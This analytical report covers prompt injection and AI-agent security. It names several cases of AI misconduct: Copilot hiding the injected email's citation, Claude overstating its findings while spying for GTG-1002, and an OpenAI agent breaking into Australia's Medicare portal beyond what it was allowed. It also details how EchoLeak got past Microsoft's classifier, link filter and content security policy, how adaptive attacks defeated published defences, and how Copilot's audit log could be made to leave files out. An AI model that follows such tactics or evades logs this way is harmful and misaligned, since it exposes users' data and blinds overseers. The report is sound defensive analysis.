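*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the email got past each of Microsoft's safeguards. The first was a classifier that checks incoming text for prompt injections. The researchers worded the instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI, so the email looked like an ordinary request from one person to another.

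The email then had to come up in one of Copilot's searches. These searches usually fetch the passages closest in meaning to the question, so an email about one subject would come up only for questions on that subject. Aim Labs therefore sent a long email with sections on topics employees often ask about, such as leave and onboarding, and put the instructions in every section. Copilot did not keep outside emails separate from internal documents, so the model received both together.

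The attacker instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information it had been given and put it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot filtered links to outside websites out of its answers, but the filter missed links written in a less common format. An employee who clicked the link would have sent the data to the attacker.

The researchers made the click unnecessary by using an image instead. Browsers fetch images automatically, so the browser would request the image's address, which contained the data, as soon as the answer appeared. The remaining barrier was Microsoft's content security policy, a list of the sites from which the page could load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft's own services were, and a Teams service would fetch any address passed to it. The browser contacted Teams, which passed the request, including the data, on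 to the attacker's server. An earlier version of the attack went through SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

Copilot normally names the documents it used for an answer, and seeing the email listed might have made the employee suspicious. But the email told its reader not to mention it, citing compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the answer. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

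"Zero-click" means the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything in the answer. They did have to use Copilot, but a routine question about leave could have been enough.

### Severity, repair and novelty

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft applied the patch on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. It published its advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim Labs published its findings.

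INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists 7.5 (high). The lower score is calculated as if the harm stays within the vulnerable component, which seems too lenient for an assistant that can read an employee's mail, files and chats.

SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, and Aim Labs knew of no affected customers. Microsoft could presumably search its server records for suspicious requests, which would give better evidence than a lack of complaints. Customers were less able to check, because the attack hid its source and a separate flaw could leave entries out of Copilot's audit log.

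Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could have used. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia says the earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could steal only very limited data. EchoLeak had neither restriction, so its novelty was how little the victim had to do. Reddy and Gujral go too far when they call it the first injection "weaponized" to steal data, since only researchers are known to have carried it out.

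### Why the model follows a stranger's instructions

When Copilot's model writes an answer, the probability of each token depends on Microsoft's standing instructions s, the employee's question u, the retrieved documents d and the answer so far:

p(yₜ | s, u, d, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The email is part of d, and its tokens enter the same calculation as Microsoft's instructions. The software can put markers around the email to show it came from outside, but the markers are also tokens. The model has only learned to give them weight, so they can't enforce a boundary.

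Removing every instruction from incoming documents wouldn't work either. "Please send me the figures by Friday" is information if the employee has asked the assistant to summarize their emails, but a task if they have asked it to act on them. The EchoLeak attack exploited this ambiguity with an email whose instructions would have made sense as a request to a human colleague.

Ravia uses the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares this to a program that lacks access to certain files getting a more privileged program to read them. Copilot had permission to read the company's documents, which the sender of the email did not.

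### Injection and jailbreaking

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the rules, for example by inventing a story to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon. In an injection through a document, the user is the victim and may have asked an innocent question. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks are mostly meant to produce content that could harm the public, while injections are meant to harm particular users by stealing their data, deleting their files or sending emails in their name.

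A company can suspend the account of someone who keeps trying to jailbreak its model, but someone who injects a prompt through a malicious email may not have an account. Suspending the employee who received the email would punish the wrong person.

A model that resists prompt injection well can still comply with malicious requests from its users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did at least about as well as Opus 5 in every prompt injection test. When tested as an agent, however, the model refused users' malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

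### What 1.8 million attempts achieved

Many researchers use "prompt injection" for both direct attacks, in which the attacker types into the chat, and indirect attacks, in which the instructions arrive in a document or other outside data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) uses the terms this way in its account of a public competition held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents built on 22 models.

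The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and a rule that attackers tried to make the agent break. In one, a shopping assistant had to refuse to buy a gun for a user identified to it as 14. In another, the attacker tried to make a medical assistant reveal a different patient's records. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules in every type of behaviour tested.

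Those totals give a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The published rates are higher because they use user sessions as the unit, and a session could contain several attempts:

| Attacker's goal | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Make the agent take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Obtain prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Give the agent a harmful objective | 7.0% | no figure |
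| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones overall, and almost nine times as often when the goal was a prohibited action. The scenarios weren't matched, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. But one would expect this result if developers had trained their models mainly to resist attacks by users, and it is a concern for agents that read email, since emails can contain indirect attacks.

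Common tricks included text formatted to look like the operator's instructions, fake reasoning that suggested the model had already approved the action, and a false notice that a new session had begun with different rules. One template, with only the harmful task changed, got Gemini 1.5 Flash to break the rules for 58% of the behaviours tested and Llama 3.3 70B for 33%. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones.

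The researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten, the rate was close to 100% for most models. More capable models weren't consistently safer. Each attack had already worked on at least one model, so these rates reflect an attacker who starts with a good collection of proven attacks.

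### Attackers who adjust to the defence

Testing a defence against a fixed list of known attacks shows only whether it stops those attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

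The automated attacks all work in a loop. A program proposes several wordings, tries each on the defended system, scores the results, revises the most promising wordings and repeats. A wording that makes the model mention the harmful action without carrying it out scores higher than one the model ignores, so even failures can guide the search. In one version, a language model rewrites the best attempts. In another, the attacking model's weights are updated to make it more likely to propose wordings that score well. The attackers in the Proofpoint case used the same idea when they altered their emails, using a score to learn which words helped.

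The table gives the highest automated success rates against eight of the defences:

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks which text is trusted | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | use a separate detector | over 90% |
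| PIGuard | uses a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | runs the task twice and compares the actions | 95% |

A benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded against the first three only 1% to 2% of the time. The table shows how often a persistent attacker succeeds after a search, so its rates don't give the chance that a single attempt will work.

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's task in the prompt, so the successful attacks got past it by presenting the harmful action as a necessary step in that task. The detectors look for suspicious text, but many successful injections looked like routine office procedure, as the EchoLeak email did. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text.

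MELON, another of these defences, runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent requests the same action both times, the instruction to do so probably came from the returned text, not the user. An attacker who knows this can add a condition telling the model to ignore the injected instructions if it's only summarising. The harmful action then appears only in the normal run, so MELON's comparison doesn't flag it. Even without using knowledge of the defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time.

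Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and showed them the detectors' confidence scores. Someone attacking another company's assistant wouldn't normally see those scores, but they could subscribe to the same product and practise on their own account. People also seem to succeed with little feedback. In a competition with over 500 participants, human attackers defeated every defence they faced. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded in every scenario. The competition set a high standard, since a defence failed if any one of hundreds of people got through, but the makers of a widely used product face at least that many attackers.

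The paper still recommends detectors as one part of a defence because they are easy to add and stop careless attackers, but it also reports that combining several of them didn't stop the adaptive attacks.

### How repetition changes a small risk

A low success rate per attempt may still be enough for an attacker who can try many times. If each injection attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker could make those attempts by sending one email to each of 1,000 employees.

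| Attempts | 0.1% chance each | 1% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

In practice, attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, which can be compared with the formula:

| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
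|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured rate rises much more slowly after the first ten attempts. A simple explanation is that some scenarios are vulnerable and others aren't. If these attacks have a 7.5% chance of success per attempt in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%, the formula gives 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the measured results. Other mixtures would also fit, but they must all include scenarios where repeating the attack achieves little.

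Whether this is good or bad news for an operator depends on how resistant their application is. At 7.5% per attempt, an attacker is more likely than not to succeed within nine attempts. The average rate doesn't show operators how vulnerable their own application is. Companies that use the same product also share its vulnerabilities. A criminal with the email that Aim Labs got to work on Copilot could have sent it to any company using the product.

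An operator can make repeated attacks harder by looking for many similar messages from one source, as developers do to detect distillation campaigns. Attackers can vary the wording and the sender, but they can't easily avoid sending the stolen data to an address they control.

### Results for the models of 2026

Developers now publish injection test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These results depend heavily on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning and no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

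For the later Opus 4.8, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in coding tasks and on 2.09% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The model did worse than Opus 4.6, but either a weaker model or better attacks could explain the difference.

Opus 5, from July, was much more resistant. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's test of indirect injection, the success rate after 15 attempts was:

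| Model | Success rate after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

This comparison is more useful than most because all four models took the same test. It supports Anthropic's statement that resistance to prompt injection was the largest improvement in Opus 5's safety as an agent. Opus 5.5 did as well or better in September, in tests without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products.

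OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, nearly 300 times as often as the direct ones. Indirect attacks also succeeded more often than direct ones in the 2025 competition, though both rates were much higher. The 2.87% can't be compared with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because OpenAI and Gray Swan used different attacks.

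An agent can still be vulnerable when every attack in a test fails. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which an automatic check replaces most requests for the user's permission. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Even if the 720 runs were independent, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% at the 95% confidence level. The result also doesn't cover attacks outside the 72 scenarios.

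Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then tried his own attack, which worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample, as Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*. Rehberger didn't give the agent any harmful instruction. He asked it to summarise a website he had built so that the agent's own attempts to get around technical problems would lead it to run his code. The agent even refused to run a suspicious program it found on the way. A defence that looks for instructions in untrusted text would find none in such an attack, so one could argue that it isn't a prompt injection, though the distinction hardly matters to the person whose computer runs the code.

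The security company PromptArmor likewise claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is based on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells AI security services and has a reason to stress the danger, just as Anthropic and OpenAI have a reason to publish good scores. But the results are compatible. The newest models seem to resist familiar attacks far better than the models of 2025 did, but someone who studies a particular product can still find an attack that works.

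### Limiting what a deceived model can do

According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, but many engineers reply that it doesn't have to be. Employees can also fall for fraudulent emails, and companies deal with this partly by limiting what one employee can do alone. OpenAI's March 2026 guidance, as summarised by the security company Penligent, similarly advises developers to design agents so that a successful manipulation has limited consequences.

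For data theft, Willison has a simple test, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". A system is in danger if it combines access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three. Taking away any one of them would have prevented the theft, whatever the email said, but each restriction makes the assistant less useful:

| Restriction | Effect on EchoLeak | What the employee loses |
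|---|---|---|
| Keep strangers' emails out of answers about internal matters | the instructions never reach the data | answers that combine a supplier's email with internal files |
| Block requests to outside servers | the data can't leave | outside images, links and some connected services |
| Remove access to private data | there is nothing to steal | most of the assistant's purpose |

Blocking outside requests is probably the best of these defenses for an assistant that only answers questions, because a missing image is a small loss. Microsoft had tried this with its content security policy, but the attack got through because a permitted Teams service forwarded requests to anyone. Blocking therefore works only if every exception is secure. Still, engineers can find and fix ordinary software flaws such as this one individually, whereas nobody can list all the wordings that might deceive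 a model.

Reddy and Gujral recommend that Copilot keep sources apart, using internal documents by default and including outside material only when the employee asks for it. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" under this rule, but in their table of defences they mark the rule as failing against the zero-click version of the attack. They didn't run any experiments to test either claim. The argument in the text is sound as long as the software can tell where each passage came from, which may be difficult if an employee has forwarded the attacker's email or copied part of it into a company document.

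Agents that act for their users are harder to contain. Suppose an employee tells an agent to pay the invoices in their inbox. The agent has to read text from strangers and move money, so the developer can't remove either ability. The software could allow payments only to approved suppliers, up to a fixed amount. A false invoice could then do little harm, but the agent couldn't pay a new supplier, and a person would have to handle every unusual bill. A stricter design would fix the list of actions before the agent opens any email. An injected instruction couldn't add a payment, but the agent couldn't respond to a legitimate invoice that asks for payment in two parts.

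Asking the user to approve each risky action lets the agent keep more of its abilities, but it takes time, and people who see hundreds of similar requests may stop reading them. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which according to Heaton has been the default since August 2026, removes most of these interruptions. Users get more done without supervising the agent, but an automatic check has to catch problems a person might have noticed.

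PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft now combines several layers of defence, including spotlighting, carefully written standing instructions and a detection service called Prompt Shields. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that a determined attacker could get past the layers that depend on a model's judgement. These layers still reduce the number of attacks that reach the fixed limits, and they may help against harms that those limits can't prevent. For example, a malicious email that can't make Copilot send data anywhere could still make it give the employee a false bank account number or leave a warning out of a summary.

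Reddy and Gujral also recommend logging the prompts, the retrieved sources and the outgoing requests. An investigator could use the list of retrieved sources to trace the strange image address in Copilot's answer back to the email, then search other employees' mailboxes for the same message.

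## The missing entries in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365's audit log is supposed to list the files and emails Copilot used for each answer. But until Microsoft fixed a flaw in August 2025, employees could keep a file's name out of the log by asking Copilot to summarise the file without linking to it. Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio had reported the flaw that July, and Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers.

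### What the log is for

Security staff use audit logs to investigate break-ins, and a hospital may need one to identify everyone who opened a patient's file. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in 2023 US officials discovered a state-linked attack on Microsoft's email service by reviewing their logs, and then alerted Microsoft. The attackers had stolen more than 60,000 emails from the State Department.

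According to Microsoft's documentation, a Copilot entry records the user, the time and the application. A field called AccessedResources lists every file, email or other item that Copilot accessed to produce the answer, with its name, location and any sensitivity label. A Microsoft employee posting as tannerbriggs (2024) told customers in June 2024 that the logs would show which files Copilot accessed.

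The entry doesn't include the full text of the question or the answer. TechInformed reports that Microsoft, in a playbook published in June 2026, directs investigators to other tools for the text. Microsoft tells them to use the entry's list of resources to work out the "blast radius", or how much data an incident may have exposed. Without that list, investigators can tell from the entry that someone used Copilot, but not what that person saw.

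When an employee opens a document directly, Microsoft 365 records a "FileAccessed" event. But when Copilot reads the document for them, the access appears only in the Copilot entry, so if that entry is missing, the log has no record of the access.

### Korman's report and Microsoft's reply

In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman says he found the flaw by accident. He was generating log entries to test a feature of his company's own product and noticed that some accesses were missing. He then found that he could cause this for any file, whenever he liked, by asking Copilot not to link to it. Copilot still read only files that the employee had permission to open.

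Korman describes the log as empty. heise online's *AI assistant* reports more precisely that Copilot created an empty entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains that the entry lacked the file's name.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describes the problem at the Black Hat conference |
| 4 July 2025 | Korman finds the flaw and reports it |
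| 7 July | Microsoft starts trying to reproduce it |
| 10 July | Korman notices that Copilot's behaviour has changed |
| 2 August | Microsoft tells him a full fix will come on 17 August and he can publish the next day |
| 14 August | Microsoft tells him it doesn't plan to disclose the flaw |
| 17 August | Microsoft completes the fix |

Korman learned of Bargury's talk only later. If both men found the same flaw, as Korman believes, it was public for a year before Microsoft fixed it, and anyone who had seen the talk could have exploited the flaw.

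Korman asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE number, the identifier under which public databases list a vulnerability. Microsoft replied that it issues numbers when customers have to act on a fix, and this one would reach them automatically. But as heise online points out, Microsoft had promised in 2024 to issue numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install, and it had done so for EchoLeak two months earlier. When Korman objected, Microsoft said that it had rated his flaw "important", not "critical", so the promise didn't apply. Korman accepts that this follows the policy, but nobody had told him about the rating before. The flaw has no CVE number, but the AI Incident Database lists it as *Incident 1218*.

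Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for most flaws in a cloud service, because customers are safe once the vendor has fixed them, but fixing a log doesn't restore the names already missing from it. Customers who knew about the flaw could have exported their old Copilot entries, picked out those with no resources listed, and looked up the text of those conversations wherever they still had it. From a question such as "Summarise the merger plan, but don't link to it", they could have worked out which file to ask about. Other customers had no reason to look, and some may have relied on the log to meet legal duties, such as those under the US health privacy law HIPAA.

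Microsoft had handled an accidental loss of logs differently. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs* reports that a bug in the company's internal monitoring software left more than two weeks of logs from several services incomplete, starting on 2 September 2024. Microsoft said it had informed every affected customer, though the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, said he knew of two that hadn't been told. Microsoft could presumably tell whose uploads had failed in that case. It may have been unable to tell which Copilot customers' logs were missing file names, but it could have warned all Copilot customers.

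### Investigating a departing employee

If a sales manager resigns to join a competitor, her company may want to know whether she looked at next year's price list during her last two weeks. An investigator would search the audit log for the file's name.

If the log is complete, the search finds an entry showing that Copilot read the price list for her at 9.40 on a Tuesday evening. The investigator can then retrieve the conversation, check whether she sent the summary to a personal account, and ask her why she needed it. The company also has a dated record to use if the dispute goes to court.

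Suppose she asked Copilot to leave out the link. The same search would find nothing because the entry wouldn't contain the file's name. A search for everything she did would still find the entry, but its list of resources would be empty, as it could be for a request to shorten a paragraph. An automatic alert is also unlikely. She needed only one Copilot event, and TechInformed reports that Microsoft's playbook treats more than 50 from one user in an hour as unusual.

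The investigator correctly writes that there is no record of the employee opening the price list. Her manager wrongly concludes that she didn't open it, and the company closes the case. The manager assumed that reading the file would have created a log entry, but the flaw prevented this.

### Random gaps and chosen gaps

An empty search result is stronger evidence that no access occurred if entries go missing at random than if users can avoid being logged. Suppose the sales manager consulted the price list three times, and the log records each access independently with probability 0.9. The probability that all three entries are missing is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If she deliberately uses a route that the log never records, the probability is 1.

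The effect on the investigation is just as large. If the investigator thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance she had read the price list, an empty search should change that estimate as follows:

| How the log behaves | Chance that three accesses leave no trace | Chance that she read the file, after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| Records everything | 0 | 0% |
| Misses one access in ten at random | 0.001 | 0.1% |
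| Misses whatever the user chooses to hide | 1 | 50% |

In the last case the investigator learns nothing from the search. Usually he or she won't know whether the employee had heard of the trick. If there is a 20% chance that she knew the trick and would have used it, and the log otherwise misses one access in ten, the probability that three accesses would leave no trace is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 0.2. After an empty search, there is then still about a 17% chance that she read the file. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that she hid it deliberately, so recording 99% of ordinary accesses instead of 90% would hardly help.

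Random gaps do more damage when the investigator needs a complete list of the files an intruder read. If the intruder used Copilot to read 50 files and the log missed one in ten, five would be missing on average, and the chance of a complete list would be 0.5%. The company would almost certainly discover the intrusion but fail to warn some of the people whose data the intruder had seen.

Missing log entries are rarely independent of each other. During the 2024 outage, the records of three accesses within a few minutes could all have been lost for the same reason. An empty resource list is not evidence of guilt either, because Copilot's flaw depended on how a request was worded. An employee who always asked for "just the summary, no links" might have left an incomplete record for months without meaning to hide anything.

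Korman also says that any organisation with Copilot licences probably has an incorrect log. He doesn't say how often entries went missing by chance, and he couldn't provide a screenshot of such a case because Copilot had shortened his chat history. He is probably right about large customers, even if the fault was rare. A company whose 1,000 employees each ask Copilot five questions a day makes about 1.25 million requests in a working year. If one in 100,000 of those were logged without a file name, about a dozen entries would be wrong. His account doesn't show whether customers' logs had only a few such errors or were unreliable in general.

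### Checking that known actions appear

Nobody can find missing entries by reading the log alone. Kumar and colleagues proposed staging attacks and checking whether the log recorded them, and the same test works with harmless actions. A tester could create several files with distinctive names, ask Copilot to summarize each one and note the times. After the entries have had time to arrive, the tester would search the log for each file name.

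The test has to check what each entry contains. According to heise online, Korman's requests did produce entries, so a tester who only counted them would have found nothing wrong. The requests also have to vary, because someone who typed "Summarise this file" a thousand times might have got a thousand correct entries and missed the flaw. A better test would include requests for a summary with and without a link, a single figure from the file, and a comparison of two files, each repeated in Word, Teams and the other applications that include Copilot.

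Office 365 for IT Pros tried Korman's method after the fix. It asked Copilot to find a recent document about the audit problem and summarise it without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The log named the files Copilot had consulted. This is good evidence that the fix worked for that kind of request, but it was a single test, and other wordings might still keep files out of the log. The same article suggests comparing the log with the compliance records that Microsoft 365 stores in users' mailboxes and with an interface that returns a user's history of AI conversations. A file that appears in one source but not the others points to a gap, although all three could miss the same file if they draw on the same data.

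Detecting an intermittent fault requires repeated tests. If the log misses one action in ten at random, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the fault. It takes 29 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test of logging in Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. It then waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of events that should appear. Four were missing: changing how users log in, changing the settings for detailed monitoring, sharing the agent and publishing it.

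Together these gaps could have let an attacker extract data through an agent and leave almost no record. Someone with permission to edit the agent could have removed its login requirement, switched off the detailed monitoring, published the new version and then questioned it from outside as an anonymous user. Microsoft's log records conversations only when the user has logged in, so the questions that extracted the data wouldn't have appeared there either.

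Datadog reported the problem on 2 September 2025. Microsoft rated it "important", as it had Korman's, and fixed it by 5 October. All four events appeared when Datadog tested again that month, but in November the entries for changes to the login and monitoring settings were missing again. Microsoft worked on a further fix. In March 2026 Datadog was still seeing those two entries only occasionally or not at all, while Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the fault. Without outside confirmation, it's hard to know whether the cause was in Microsoft's service or specific to Datadog's account. Either way, an organisation that had tested only in October would have trusted entries that later stopped appearing, so it makes sense to repeat the test after software updates.

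### Products that don't log at all

Some developers say when a product doesn't produce audit records. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, a help page for its AI browser, stated in July 2026 that Atlas sent no records to the interface that companies use to collect logs from ChatGPT, or to security-monitoring software. OpenAI told companies not to use Atlas with regulated or confidential data. Atlas was off for customers with an Enterprise plan until an administrator enabled it, but it was on by default for those with a Business plan, so a Business customer whose administrator hadn't read the page could have lacked these records without knowing it.

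Anthropic gave a similar warning in March 2026 about Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Cowork's activity didn't appear in audit logs or data exports. Its conversation history was stored on the user's computer, so an employee under investigation might have controlled the main record of their actions. Companies could separately collect data on usage and tool activity, but Anthropic said this data couldn't replace an audit log.

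Anthropic has since closed much of this gap. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a trial version, for Enterprise customers, that returns each session's prompts, answers and tool calls and the user's identity. The trial version left out Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. Later Anthropic documentation also lists Claude in Chrome and the Claude add-ins for Microsoft and Google office software as covered.

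A published gap is much easier to deal with than the one Korman found, because a company can block the product or keep sensitive files away from it. But if the company logs ChatGPT and also allows Atlas, an employee who reads the help page can learn that Atlas leaves no audit record and choose to use it.

There seem to be no reliable figures on how many organisations record what their staff and agents do with AI. Simply asking them would probably give too high a number. Microsoft turns on Copilot logging automatically for organisations that use its audit service, so companies affected by the flaw Korman reported could honestly have said that they recorded AI activity. They might also have had no record of other developers' AI applications, because Microsoft's logging for those is off by default and costs extra. It would be more useful to ask organisations which AI products their logs cover,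 and when someone last checked that known actions appeared in them.

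## Reconstructing two intrusions carried out by AI agents

Korman could test Copilot's log because he knew which files he had asked about. But when an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers, no single organisation has a complete record. The developer has records of what the model read and wrote, the victim may have records of what happened on its servers, and whoever set the task may have others.

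In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it links to the Chinese state was using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. In June 2026 an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told the government 83 days later.

### How Anthropic found the espionage campaign

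Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. Human operators picked the targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group's software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to several copies of Claude Code. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were doing defensive testing.

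Anthropic detected the attack in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations "as appropriate". It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and published its report in November. The report doesn't give the date of the first attack, so outsiders can't tell how long the group worked undetected.

Anthropic recorded thousands of requests at the peak, at several operations per second. Nobody can type that fast, so software must have been sending them. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person. Anthropic concludes that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own.

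The speed of the requests is weaker evidence for that figure than Anthropic suggests. It rules out a person writing each request, but the group's software could have made many of the decisions and sent Claude individual tasks at the same rate. The text of the requests would show whether Claude or the software made those decisions, but Anthropic only describes the requests and doesn't reproduce any.

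The percentage also has no stated unit. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is between about 1% and 14%. The human share of important decisions would be much larger, since people chose the targets and approved both the break-ins and the final theft of data.

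Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude. The group's software tracked each attack and combined results from different sessions, and the effects on the victims' systems would appear only in the victims' own logs. Claude kept detailed notes on the services, passwords and data it had found, which helped the operators hand work over to each other. But it often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so an investigator who relied on those notes could have counted break-ins that never happened. The attacked server's reply is better evidence that a password worked.

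### What outsiders could check

After a break-in, investigators often publish technical indicators that other organisations can search for in their own logs, such as the network addresses the attackers used and the hashes of their files (short fingerprints calculated from the files' contents). Anthropic's report contains no such indicators, and security researchers criticised the omission soon after publication. The report also gives no evidence that the group is linked to the Chinese state.

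File hashes might not have helped much, because the group relied mostly on open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use. Network addresses would have been more useful. Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, but that helped only the victims it had identified. If the same group also attacked a company through another developer's model, Anthropic's records wouldn't show it, and the company had nothing to search for. Publishing the addresses in November would probably not have warned the attackers, who already knew that Anthropic had banned their accounts.

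### The breach of the Medicare portal

The Australian case is better documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it moved on to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which Services Australia runs.

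The agent found that it could run commands on the server by sending them through the public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

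| Stage | GTG-1002 | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Action | start date unpublished | 19 June 2026 |
| Detection | mid-September 2025 | by 12 August, by OpenAI |
| Understanding | ten-day investigation | Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September |
| Notice to those affected | dates unpublished | 10 September |
| Public announcement | November 2025 | 24 September |

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June in his *Press conference* (2026), presumably because it was still that day in the United States.

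### Where the 97 days went

The longest delay, up to 54 days, came before OpenAI noticed the breach. Missing records don't seem to have been the main cause. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it must have kept enough information about this run to recognise what had happened, but nobody had examined that information in June.

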